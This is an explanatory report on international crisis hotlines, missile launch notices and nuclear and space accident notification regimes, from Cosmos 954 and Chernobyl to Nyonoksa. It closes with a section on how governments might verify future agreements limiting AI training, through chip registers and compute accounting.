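American officials have sometimes struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing spent about twelve hours trying to get senior officials to take his calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused the US defence secretary's request to talk. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

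The equipment worked on that occasion, and the request arrived. Beijing treats such contacts partly as a reward for good relations, which it can withhold. In August 2022 it cancelled several military dialogues to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Chinese officials have also compared crisis hotlines to seat belts for a speeding driver. In their view, American ships and aircraft should stay farther from China's coast, and hotlines only encourage them to come closer. This argument is serious, because close encounters may become more frequent if better communication makes them feel safer. However, the American and Soviet navies kept operating close to each other after 1972 and, according to Lehman, had fewer dangerous incidents.

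Copying the 1972 agreement might not solve the problem. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, a critique of the idea, points out that much of China's harassment is done by coast guard vessels, fishing boats and small cargo ships, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. It also argues that Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the world's oceans, while Washington and Beijing disagree about the law of the sea. China joined a voluntary 2014 code on unplanned naval encounters, but only after objecting to earlier drafts that hinted it would be legally binding.

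The other lesson of the Soviet case, the value of a fixed meeting schedule, is easier to apply elsewhere. The 1972 agreement set an annual meeting, so staying away in 1980 would have looked like a breach. American and Chinese officials have held maritime safety talks under a 1998 agreement, but China has felt free to cancel meetings. A fixed schedule makes a refusal to meet more obvious and gives officers a chance to meet before they need something from each other.

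The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among European and North American states, allows one state to ask another about unusual military activity, but it cannot guarantee a reply. Raynova notes that the reply is due within 48 hours, and that the asking state may then call a meeting within another 48. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022 to ask about the Russian troops near its border. Russia neither answered nor came to the meeting, and it invaded on 24 February.

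### Can a hotline be worth having if the other side lies?

Advocates such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, argue that the hotline and the risk reduction centres make escalation less likely by letting the two adversaries talk during a crisis. Nobody can count the wars such talks prevented. In most of the examples, both leaders already wanted to avoid war and might have found another way to say so.

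Sceptics can point to December 1979, when President Carter used the hotline to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops. Those troops had just killed the Afghan leader who had supposedly invited them. Carter's protest did not stop the invasion, but the lie misled nobody for long, since Carter said publicly that the reply was untrue and that the episode had changed his view of Soviet intentions.

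Launch notices are harder to abuse. A country that announced a test to disguise an attack could create at most a few minutes of doubt. The notice gives a launch area and an impact area, and radar can show within minutes whether a missile is heading somewhere else. A disarming attack would also need many missiles, and a notice of one test would not account for hundreds of launches.

A less obvious drawback of launch notices is that when two countries announce every test, an unannounced launch looks more alarming than it would if they announced none. A clerical error can then do real damage, especially if the rocket is unfamiliar and relations are bad. This is a reason to include acknowledgements and checks, and to cover as many kinds of rocket as possible. Ending the notices does not seem justified, since every launch would then need explaining.

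On balance, these channels help most when one government knows something the other doesn't and both would want it shared, as in the *Liberty* incident. They do little when a government has decided to attack. They cost very little compared with the weapons involved, so they are worth keeping even if they only rarely prevent a mistake.

### What still works in late 2026

The US-Russian launch notices have survived the war in Ukraine and the end of New START. In March 2023 a Russian deputy foreign minister seemed to say that all missile notices had stopped, but the next day he said Russia would keep to the 1988 agreement. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said an automatic warning had gone to the United States through the risk reduction centres 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed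 receiving notice. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, so Russia probably had no duty to send a warning. It presumably did not want American satellites to detect a large, unfamiliar missile without explanation, and it could use the existing centres to notify the United States.

When New START expired, Russia's Foreign Ministry declared that neither party had any remaining obligations under the treaty (*Statement Concerning the Expiration of the Russia-US New START Treaty*, 2026). The 1987 and 1988 agreements, however, have no end date, and either party must give 12 months' written notice to leave. According to the Russian state outlet RT, the ministry said in August 2026 that it was still exchanging launch notices with the United States.

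The hotline also still exists. The Kremlin's spokesman said in November 2024 that the two presidents had a secure line that could carry video but were not using it at the time. The two militaries have kept an emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*, and agreed in February 2026 to resume the regular high-level talks they had suspended before the invasion. The two navies met for a review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). No later review is publicly known, though neither country has left the 1972 agreement.

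On 10 May 2025, the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations used the army hotline between their countries to agree to stop four days of fighting.

The widest gap is between China and the United States, which have no launch notification agreement. China has had one with Russia since 2009, so it does not object to the practice in principle. Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* reports that a Chinese submarine launched what appeared to be a ballistic missile into the Pacific on 6 July 2026. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) cites Taiwanese sources who put the impact about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. It adds that China had warned several countries and closed off sea and airspace around the test area.

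The United States and 40 other countries complained in Geneva on 11 August that recent testing in the Pacific had not followed standard practice. They asked for at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range missile or space rocket. They wanted the notice to include the type of missile, the launch window and the launch area, according to the version of the appeal published by Latvia's Foreign Ministry. Russia dismissed the appeal as legally unfounded and said it was meant for countries without launch notification arrangements.

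The American, Russian and Chinese presidents reaffirmed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet. The preamble of the 1988 launch agreement contains the same sentence. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) had urged the five recognised nuclear powers to begin sustained talks on reducing risks without waiting for negotiations on limits. A launch agreement that included China would be an easy place to start, because the 1988 text has only six articles and China would have to reveal little more than it already does when it warns ships and airliners which areas to avoid.

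## Cosmos 954 and Chernobyl: accidents that cross borders

An accident is harder to report than a planned launch, because the government responsible may not yet understand what has happened. Two Soviet accidents, the crash of the satellite Cosmos 954 in 1978 and the Chernobyl reactor explosion in 1986, led to most of the international rules on warning and helping the countries affected.

### A reactor falls out of orbit

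The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977 to track American warships by radar. A small nuclear reactor powered it, and *COSMOS 954*, an American paper on the satellite's re-entry, puts the fuel at 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Operators normally ended such a mission by pushing the reactor into a much higher orbit, where it would stay for centuries while its most dangerous contents decayed, but they lost control of Cosmos 954 before they could do this.

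Sources disagree about when Moscow first warned anyone about the satellite. Power and Keeling (2018) write in *Cleaning up Cosmos* that the Soviet Union notified the United States in December 1977 that it would probably fall on North America. According to Time's *Cosmos 954*, the Americans raised the matter. Their tracking predicted the fall, and on 12 January 1978 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, called in the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to ask how enriched the uranium was. Not fully satisfied with the answer, Brzezinski pressed for details until Dobrynin assured him that the reactor could not explode like a bomb.

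Time's version fits better with the Soviet news agency TASS, which later dated the failure to 6 January, according to the CIA's *COSMOS 954, Crash of a RORSAT* (1978). But a December warning is still possible, since The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Morning Light* describes the satellite as behaving abnormally almost from launch.

Neither superpower warned the public. Canada's nuclear accident team heard about the satellite only four days before it fell. A British newspaper quoted in the CIA memorandum complained that the Americans had taken almost three weeks to tell other governments.

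Cosmos 954 entered the atmosphere over western Canada at 11:53 GMT on 24 January. That day the Soviet Union publicly admitted for the first time that the satellite was in trouble, and a Canadian official told the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa that his government was surprised to have had no warning. According to Canada's statement of claim, which JAXA reproduces in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the ambassador replied that his government had expected the satellite to come down that day, perhaps with some pieces landing near the Aleutian Islands, and that any contamination would be insignificant. He offered to send specialists. The Canadians answered that they urgently needed information about the reactor.

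Canada received the information in two diplomatic notes, dated 21 March and 31 May. It found the second note particularly useful, but that note came almost six weeks after the main search had ended.

### Looking for the debris

Canada accepted American help at once and turned down the Soviet offer. The United States sent a 120-person team that specialised in finding lost nuclear material, according to the Government of Canada's *Operation Morning Light*. Canada's team consisted of part-time volunteers from the armed forces. Aircraft with gamma-ray detectors flew a grid over the snow, and ground crews then checked each detection with Geiger counters. Their equipment often failed in the cold.

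The satellite had scattered debris over an estimated 124,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. Most of the pieces were no bigger than grains of pepper, though a few of the larger ones were radioactive enough to kill. By October searchers had recovered more than 4,000 particles and fragments, including over sixty from a single backyard in the town of Fort Smith. All the recovered pieces together made up about 0.1 per cent of the satellite's radioactive material. Searchers never found the reactor core, and officials presumed that it had disintegrated high in the atmosphere. The ambassador had therefore been roughly right about the reactor, but wrong to suggest that the debris that reached the ground would need only very limited measures.

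Thousands of people, most of them Indigenous, lived and hunted in the area, though official statements often described it as wasteland. Particles fell on nine communities. Power and Keeling argue that officials used the search results to dismiss residents' worries even though the search instruments kept failing. Canadian officials also did a bad job of explaining the danger to the people under the satellite's path, which they would have had to do even if the Soviets had warned Ottawa promptly.

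### The finder's duties and the launcher's

Two treaties already covered objects that fall from space. The 1968 Rescue Agreement mainly protects astronauts. A state that learns of a crew in distress on its territory must immediately notify the launching state and the UN Secretary-General, take all possible steps to rescue the crew, and return them promptly. A state must also report any space object it finds and, if the launching state asks, recover and return the object at that state's expense.

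If the object may be hazardous, the country where it landed can call on the launching state to remove the danger. The launching state must then act immediately, under that country's direction and control. The agreement does not require the launching state to warn anyone that a dangerous object is falling. In January 1978 Canada therefore had a clear duty to tell Moscow that it had found pieces of Cosmos 954, but Moscow had no equally clear duty to tell Canada to expect them. The consultation clause of the Outer Space Treaty did not create one, since it concerns planned activities. After the crash, Sweden's foreign minister complained that no country had to inform those under a falling satellite.

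Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. This makes sense because people on the ground have no way to investigate why a foreign satellite failed. In orbit, where both sides have chosen to take the risk, a state pays only if it was at fault, which is hard to show. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one, and neither country made a public claim.

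The claims procedure has several deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Present the claim through diplomats | Within a year of the damage, or of identifying the launching state |
| Negotiate | One year, after which either side can demand a commission |
| Appoint a member each and agree on a chairman | Two months for the members, four for the chairman |
| Ask the UN Secretary-General to choose the chairman if they can't agree | A further two months |
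| Commission decides | Within a year, unless it needs longer |

A state cannot block the procedure by refusing to appoint its member of the commission, because the chairman then decides the case alone. But the commission's award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound by it. The convention is also weak on emergency help, requiring other states only to "examine the possibility" of assistance after large-scale damage.

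### What Canada asked for and what it got

Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the one-year deadline. It did not claim the full cost of the search:

| | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, January to April 1978 | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| Second phase, April to October 1978 | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Both phases | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

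Canada said its claim included only costs that arose solely because of the crash. It presumably left out soldiers' pay and aircraft upkeep that it would have funded anyway, which would explain why it claimed a much smaller share of the cost of the military phase than of the contractors' work that followed.

The Soviet Union could not dispute that the satellite was its own, but it was less clear that the satellite had caused "damage". The convention defines this as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, and Cosmos 954 had injured nobody and destroyed no buildings. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that it had searched for the debris to prevent worse damage. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (2016) notes that the claim also drew on the Rescue Agreement. The agreement was a weaker basis because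 its rule on expenses applies when the launching state has asked for its property back.

After three rounds of talks, the two governments settled on 2 April 1981 for C$3 million, which UPI (1981) described as less than half the original claim and which was about 21 per cent of what Canada had spent. The settlement mentions neither the convention nor liability, so it does not establish whether a clean-up counts as damage. But the convention probably helped Canada get paid. A commission under the convention would very likely have found the Soviet Union responsible, and C$3 million was a small sum to pay to avoid a public hearing about a spy satellite.

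### Fourteen years to agree on a warning

In November 1978 the UN authorised a working group on nuclear-powered satellites. This led to the *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space*, a set of quite detailed recommendations that the General Assembly adopted in 1992.

If a satellite with a nuclear power source malfunctions and radioactive material may return to Earth, the launching state should inform the countries concerned and the Secretary-General as soon as it knows of the malfunction. The message should give:

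- the satellite's identity, function, and place and date of launch
- the data needed to predict its orbit, lifetime and impact area
- the type of power source
- the likely form and amount of radioactive material that would reach the ground

The launching state should also send updates, more often as re-entry approaches. Other states with tracking stations should share what they know, a rule that would have applied to the United States in 1978. If TASS gave the right date for the failure, these rules would have given Canada up to 18 days' warning instead of four.

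The principles also resolve the argument over "damage". Compensation should include the costs of search, recovery and clean-up, and of any help from third countries. This would have made Canada's claim much easier to argue, although the parties would still have had to settle which costs were reasonable.

### Chernobyl: 68 hours

At 01:23 on Saturday 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The wind carried radioactive material north-west. On Monday, workers on the morning shift at Forsmark, a Swedish power station about 1,100 kilometres away, set off the radiation monitors, and staff first suspected that the material came from their own plant.

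| Moscow time (two hours ahead of Sweden) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April, 01:23 | Reactor 4 explodes |
| 27 April, 14:00 | Soviet authorities begin to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat |
| 28 April, about 09:00 | Workers at Forsmark set off the monitors |
| 28 April, about 12:00 | Reports reach Sweden's radiation protection institute |
| 28 April, about 17:30 | The Swedes rule out Forsmark as the source |
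| 28 April, 21:00 | Moscow television announces an accident at Chernobyl |

Jensen and Lindhe describe in *Monitoring the fallout* how Swedish staff found high readings on the ground around Forsmark and then all along the east coast. Defence scientists determined that the material had not come from a bomb test, and analysts traced the winds back towards the south-western Soviet Union. According to Kyiv Post, the Swedish embassy in Moscow asked Soviet officials twice that day whether there had been an accident, and they denied it both times. The eventual Soviet announcement was four sentences long. UPI (1986) reported that it was the first time the Soviet Union had acknowledged a nuclear accident.

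Sweden had to decide for itself when to keep cows off contaminated grass, and the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records that the country temporarily restricted grazing to protect the milk supply. Poland, which was closer, began giving children iodine on the evening of 29 April. Iodine tablets stop the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine, but they work best just before exposure or within a few hours of it, so each day's delay made them less useful.

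The Soviet Union had helped draft the IAEA's 1984 guidelines on reporting such accidents, but they were not binding. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, what difference a treaty would have made, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

### Early notification

The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) shows that experts from 62 states drafted two conventions between 21 July and 15 August. The Agency's members adopted both by consensus on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and fifty countries signed immediately.

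The full text of the first is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). A state has to notify others if an accident meets four conditions:

1. It involves a listed facility or activity, such as a fuel plant, a waste store or "any nuclear reactor wherever located".
2. It releases radioactive material or is likely to.
3. The material has crossed an international border or may do so.
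4. The release could be "of radiological safety significance for another State".

The list is broad enough to include a reactor on a satellite or a submarine. The fourth condition is much vaguer because the convention doesn't say what radiation level counts as significant. The state where the accident happened makes the first judgment.

If all four conditions apply, that state owes two kinds of message to the countries that may be affected and to the IAEA:

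| Message | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | "Forthwith" | The fact of the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location |
| Further information | Promptly, with updates at appropriate intervals | The cause and likely course of the accident; the amount, make-up and height of the release; weather and water conditions; monitoring results; protective measures taken or planned |

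The height of the release matters because winds at different altitudes can carry material in different directions. The state has to supply only the data it has at the time, so incomplete data doesn't justify a delay. It should also answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

The IAEA mainly relays information. It must forward the first notice immediately and give further details to any member that asks. Each party must keep a contact point available around the clock, and the Agency maintains the list of these contacts. But the convention gives the Agency no power to declare that an accident has happened, demand data or send investigators.

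The list of activities covered by the duty to notify does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3 a state "may" report accidents outside that duty, and the five recognised nuclear powers made a purely political promise to report weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. IAEA Bulletin (1998) calls accidents connected with nuclear weapons and weapon tests the only exception to the duty. In practice the exception is large, because a weapons accident is the kind a government is most likely to hide.

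### Asking for help

The second convention, which appears in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), applies more widely. Any party that needs help after a nuclear accident or radiological emergency can ask for it, wherever the accident began and whether or not anything crossed a border. In September 1987 scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and the caesium inside killed four people. The contamination stayed in Brazil, but the Brazilian government could still call in foreign doctors and radiation specialists through the Agency.

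The country asking for help says what it needs. Each state that receives the request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. To speed this up, the parties tell the Agency in advance which experts and equipment they could send.

The host country has overall control on its territory, while someone the helping country names stays in immediate charge of its people and equipment. The Rescue Agreement has a similar rule for hazardous objects. Both rules exist because few governments would admit foreign teams they could not direct.

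Help may be free. If it isn't, the host must reimburse the helper, which is supposed to consider the needs of poorer countries and countries without nuclear plants when setting terms. Foreign staff are exempt from tax and immune from arrest and lawsuits over their work. The host handles claims if they accidentally injure someone or damage property while helping, and compensates the helper for staff killed or injured, unless the person responsible acted with wilful misconduct. A state can opt out of many of these protections when it joins the treaty, so a helper needs to check which rules its host has accepted.

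Neither convention provides compensation for victims of an accident abroad. West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl, mostly contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, saying that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed to settle liability. Canada had received C$3 million for the Cosmos 954 debris, although it injured nobody, because a treaty made the launching state liable. No such treaty bound the Soviet Union for accidents at its power stations.

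### Fukushima: prompt notice, poor information

The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan severely tested the conventions. An earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's power on 11 March 2011, and three reactors later melted down. Japan informed the IAEA on the day of the earthquake. The government could hardly have hidden the accident, because television crews were filming the plant, but it also had no apparent wish to do so.

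Other governments had more trouble finding out how bad the accident was. Japan first rated it at level 4 on the international seven-point scale, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the same as Chernobyl, on 12 April. On 16 March the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away, although Japan had evacuated only the area within 20 kilometres. The advice rested partly on a mistaken belief that a pool of used fuel had lost its water. More information from Japan might have corrected the mistake, but Japanese officials were struggling to get reliable readings themselves.

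On 4 April the plant's owner began to release about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the Pacific to make room for water that was more dangerous. South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning. Japan could easily have told its neighbours first, because the release was planned. In June the Japanese government conceded that its notice had not always been sufficient and that it had been unable to match foreign offers of help with its responders' needs. The assistance convention provides contact points for such offers, but each government still has to decide who will sort them.

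The test-ban organisation's sensors detected the Fukushima release within a day and followed it around the northern hemisphere, so Japan could expect other governments to check its figures. In September 2011 the IAEA's members also gave the Agency the task of analysing emergencies and explaining how they might develop, rather than only forwarding messages.

### Ruthenium from nowhere

In late September and early October 2017, air filters in most European countries collected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. The cloud contained almost nothing but ruthenium, which suggested it came from a plant that processes used fuel, because a reactor accident would have released many other radioactive elements too. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether anything had happened, and none reported an accident.

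France's radiation safety institute worked backwards from the readings and the winds, and in November it placed the source between the Volga and the Urals, the region where the Mayak reprocessing plant lies. Russia's weather service then published measurements from Argayash, about 30 kilometres from Mayak, where ruthenium levels in late September had been almost a thousand times higher than in the previous month. The state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any accident. Russian experts suggested that a satellite might have burned up, but the IAEA found no record of a satellite carrying ruthenium falling at that time.

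In 2019 the French scientist Olivier Masson and colleagues used more than a thousand air measurements to trace the release to the southern Urals on 26 or 27 September 2017, and estimated it at about 250 terabecquerels. This is strong evidence for the region and good evidence for the type of plant. It identifies Mayak by elimination, because no other known plant in the area fits. Russia has never accepted the finding.

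Even if Russia had admitted the release, it could have denied a duty to report it. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so on a narrow reading they had no "radiological safety significance for another State". The French institute estimated that a release of that size in France would have required protective measures for people within a few kilometres of the source. The convention doesn't cover that danger if it is confined to the country where the accident happened. Governments downwind still had reason to want an explanation, since they had to check their own plants and decide whether their food was safe.

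Under the convention, they could have asked Russia for formal talks and, after a year, taken the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of that last step when it joins, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. No government publicly started such a case over the ruthenium.

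### Nyonoksa: a military reactor

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed several people at Nyonoksa, a Russian missile range on the White Sea. The defence ministry blamed a rocket engine and said that radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation and then took the report off its website. On 10 August Rosatom said that five of its staff had died while working on an "isotope power source".

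Later that month the Russian weather service identified short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum in the air. Splitting uranium or plutonium produces this mixture, but a simple isotope battery does not, so outside experts concluded that a reactor had been running. In October Thomas DiNanno, an American official, told a UN committee that the Russians had been recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed when a nuclear reaction caused the explosion.

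Seismic and infrasound stations in the test-ban network had recorded the blast, but two Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data two days after it, and two more followed within days. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary, which was hard to dispute while the test-ban treaty was not in force. The stations later resumed transmission and began sending the missing data. Russia could stop transmission from the stations it hosted, but not from those in Norway and other neighbouring countries.

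The early notification convention covers reactors "wherever located", which seems to include one in a missile. Russia could have answered in its defence that the missile was a weapon and so fell under the voluntary rule. It could also have pointed out that hardly any radioactivity left the country. Norway measured a trace of radioactive iodine near the border in the following days but could not link it to the explosion.

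### A firmer trigger or a wider membership

Outside sensors contradicted official silence or denials in four of these five cases, and they have probably made it impossible to conceal a large release completely. But air filters are a poor substitute for a warning because they detect material only after it has arrived, as happened in Sweden after Chernobyl. Tracking a satellite gives more time, but the American trackers who followed Cosmos 954 could not tell what would survive re-entry and still had to ask Moscow about the reactor.

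The early notification convention is weakest when a government has the most to hide, because that government decides whether the accident meets the conditions for notification. It could also delay a warning without lying. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, attributed the delay over Chernobyl to officials not realising that the contamination would cross the border. If that was true, the convention would not clearly have required an earlier warning.

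In 1986 the Netherlands suggested a better criterion, asking states to voluntarily report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. This depends on what a government has already done rather than on its forecast of where the wind will carry a release. Chernobyl would have met the criterion no later than when buses began to leave Pripyat, 31 hours before the television announcement. The criterion would have been less useful in 2017, when Russia reported no protective measures. A duty to answer questions would help more in such cases. If another country presented readings that pointed to a release, the suspected country would have to reply within a fixed time, as the test-ban treaty provides.

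The conference referred the Dutch idea and other proposals for a stronger text to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Blix defended the result as "the common denominator that was achievable today". His defence was reasonable, because a convention without the Soviet Union would have been of little use after Chernobyl, and a duty to report weapons accidents would probably have kept all five nuclear powers out. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counts 128 parties to the assistance convention, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan joined both conventions in 2025. Membership gives a country a contact point and a place on the IAEA's list, which are useful even if it never has to report an accident.

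Many states accepted a soft duty, but they might also have accepted a firmer one. In 1972, the superpowers accepted liability for damage from falling satellites, even without fault, under a convention that roughly a hundred states have now joined. States may have been willing to accept this because the convention's awards are not automatically binding and few satellites cause damage.

The early notification convention allows groups of states to take on further obligations among themselves, and the twelve members of the European Community did this in December 1987. Each must notify the others when it takes widespread measures to protect its population from a radiological emergency, or when it detects abnormal radiation that is likely to harm public health and acts on it. The agreement is binding and close to the Dutch proposal, but it does not cover Russia, where both the ruthenium cloud and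 the Nyonoksa explosion almost certainly began.

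## Proposals to carry these features into agreements on advanced AI

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. Researchers have started to work out how governments could check compliance with such a treaty, and many draw on experience with nuclear arms control. The United States and China took a smaller step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

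A developer trains an AI model by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, often for months. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The developer can then copy the weights and run the model wherever there are enough chips. A treaty could regulate the training, for instance by capping the number of arithmetic operations in one run, as well as the finished model, for instance by requiring safety tests before release.

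### What inspectors would have to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide verification into correctness and completeness, much as nuclear inspectors do. To verify correctness, inspectors would have to confirm that declared training runs and test results are genuine. To verify completeness, they would have to establish that known data centres are doing no undeclared work and that the country has no secret ones.

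*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with the chips. Their supply chain is narrow, so inspectors could register chips at the factory and track them from there. The paper suggests that searching for secret data centres would be less reliable, partly because a developer may be able to split a training run among many sites.

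Most of the proposed tools have a counterpart in an older treaty:

| Proposed tool | Nearest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | New START's serial numbers for missiles | Misses smuggled chips |
| Accounts of what the chips calculated | IAEA accounts of uranium and plutonium | Small unexplained shares add up |
| Satellite pictures and power data | National technical means | Don't show what the chips are calculating |
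| Data-centre inspections and cameras | IAEA inspections and cameras | Expose secrets; the host must agree |
| Tamper-evident records from the chips | Seals, and authenticated data from test-ban stations | The chip's maker or owner may find a way round them |
| Devices that check data passing between chips | Monitors at missile factory gates | Nobody has yet proved them against a hostile state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The defector who described Soviet biological weapons work | Few people may know, and they may stay loyal |

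Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. A less intrusive method is for each chip to prove roughly where it is. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time how long it takes to return a reply signed with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. But if someone extracts the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place.

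To find out how the chips are used, both reports propose "compute accounting", which resembles the IAEA's material balance. The owner records every job, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the unverified chip time must be too short for a forbidden run.

Suppose a treaty bans undeclared runs of more than 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run at the threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If inspectors verify 95 per cent of them, the remaining 450,000 are about 16 per cent of what the run needs. But in a country with 20 such data centres, the unverified time adds up to 9 million chip-days, enough for three such runs. Inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants, where a small unverified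 share of the material can be enough for a weapon.

To use that leftover time, the developer would have to link chips at different sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing this by limiting the flow of data. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection could carry a model's text answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training.

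Inspectors also need to know that the owner's records are true. They could re-run parts of a declared job and compare the results, but only in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used, but identifying a job from its power use alone would probably be too difficult if a government were trying to disguise it.

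Inspectors of finished models would have to confirm that the model a developer submits for testing is the one it releases. Monitors at the Votkinsk missile factory similarly checked that banned missiles were not leaving as permitted ones. Some AI chips can already run a program in a protected area whose contents neither side can read. Inspectors could use this to test a model without seeing its weights, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would resist a determined government. The tests are also immature, so even an authentic result might be weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

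### How much preparation is left

In 2023 Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale AI training would be no harder than those that negotiators had managed in nuclear arms control. Companies and governments that want to hide their data centres might still agree to disclose them, as nearly all countries have disclosed their nuclear power plants and the superpowers disclosed their missile bases. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The lack of precedent need not rule out verification either, because all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For instance, American and Soviet inspectors inspected intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones.

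Baker recommended that engineers develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and that governments set up an incomplete verification system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. Baker conceded that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority at the time, so they might not accept the burdens they had accepted for nuclear weapons.

In a later report, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For example, researchers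 would still have to find ways to check that a finished chip matches its published design and to build small data centres that rival governments can secure together.

Scher and Thiergart likewise judge that most of the methods need years of research, but they think one device, a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips, could be ready in under two years. In the meantime, inspectors could often make up for missing technology by getting more access. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear.

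Several imperfect layers of verification can be much better than one. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, at least one would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. But the layers may fail together. If smugglers kept 50,000 chips off the register, every layer that depends on the register would miss them, because the chips would carry no monitoring devices and appear in no accounts. The human sources matter because they do not depend on the register, although nobody can say how well they work.

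### Declaring every large training run

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a deliberately demanding example. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and carry it out only under monitoring. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large data centres to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access if something looked wrong.

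The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was doing, without requiring either to stop training larger models. This makes it closer to the 1988 agreement on missile launches than to a limit on missiles. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expected a small lead to last and both feared the consequences of reacting to a surprise. If a lead could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to announce its next step.

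The main difficulty, which Daley takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that a state must reveal enough to show it is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter sites that do both permitted and forbidden work. A large data centre is easy to find, like a missile silo, but it may serve hospitals, software companies and an intelligence agency at once.

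| What a monitor might need to see | How it helps to verify the declaration | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
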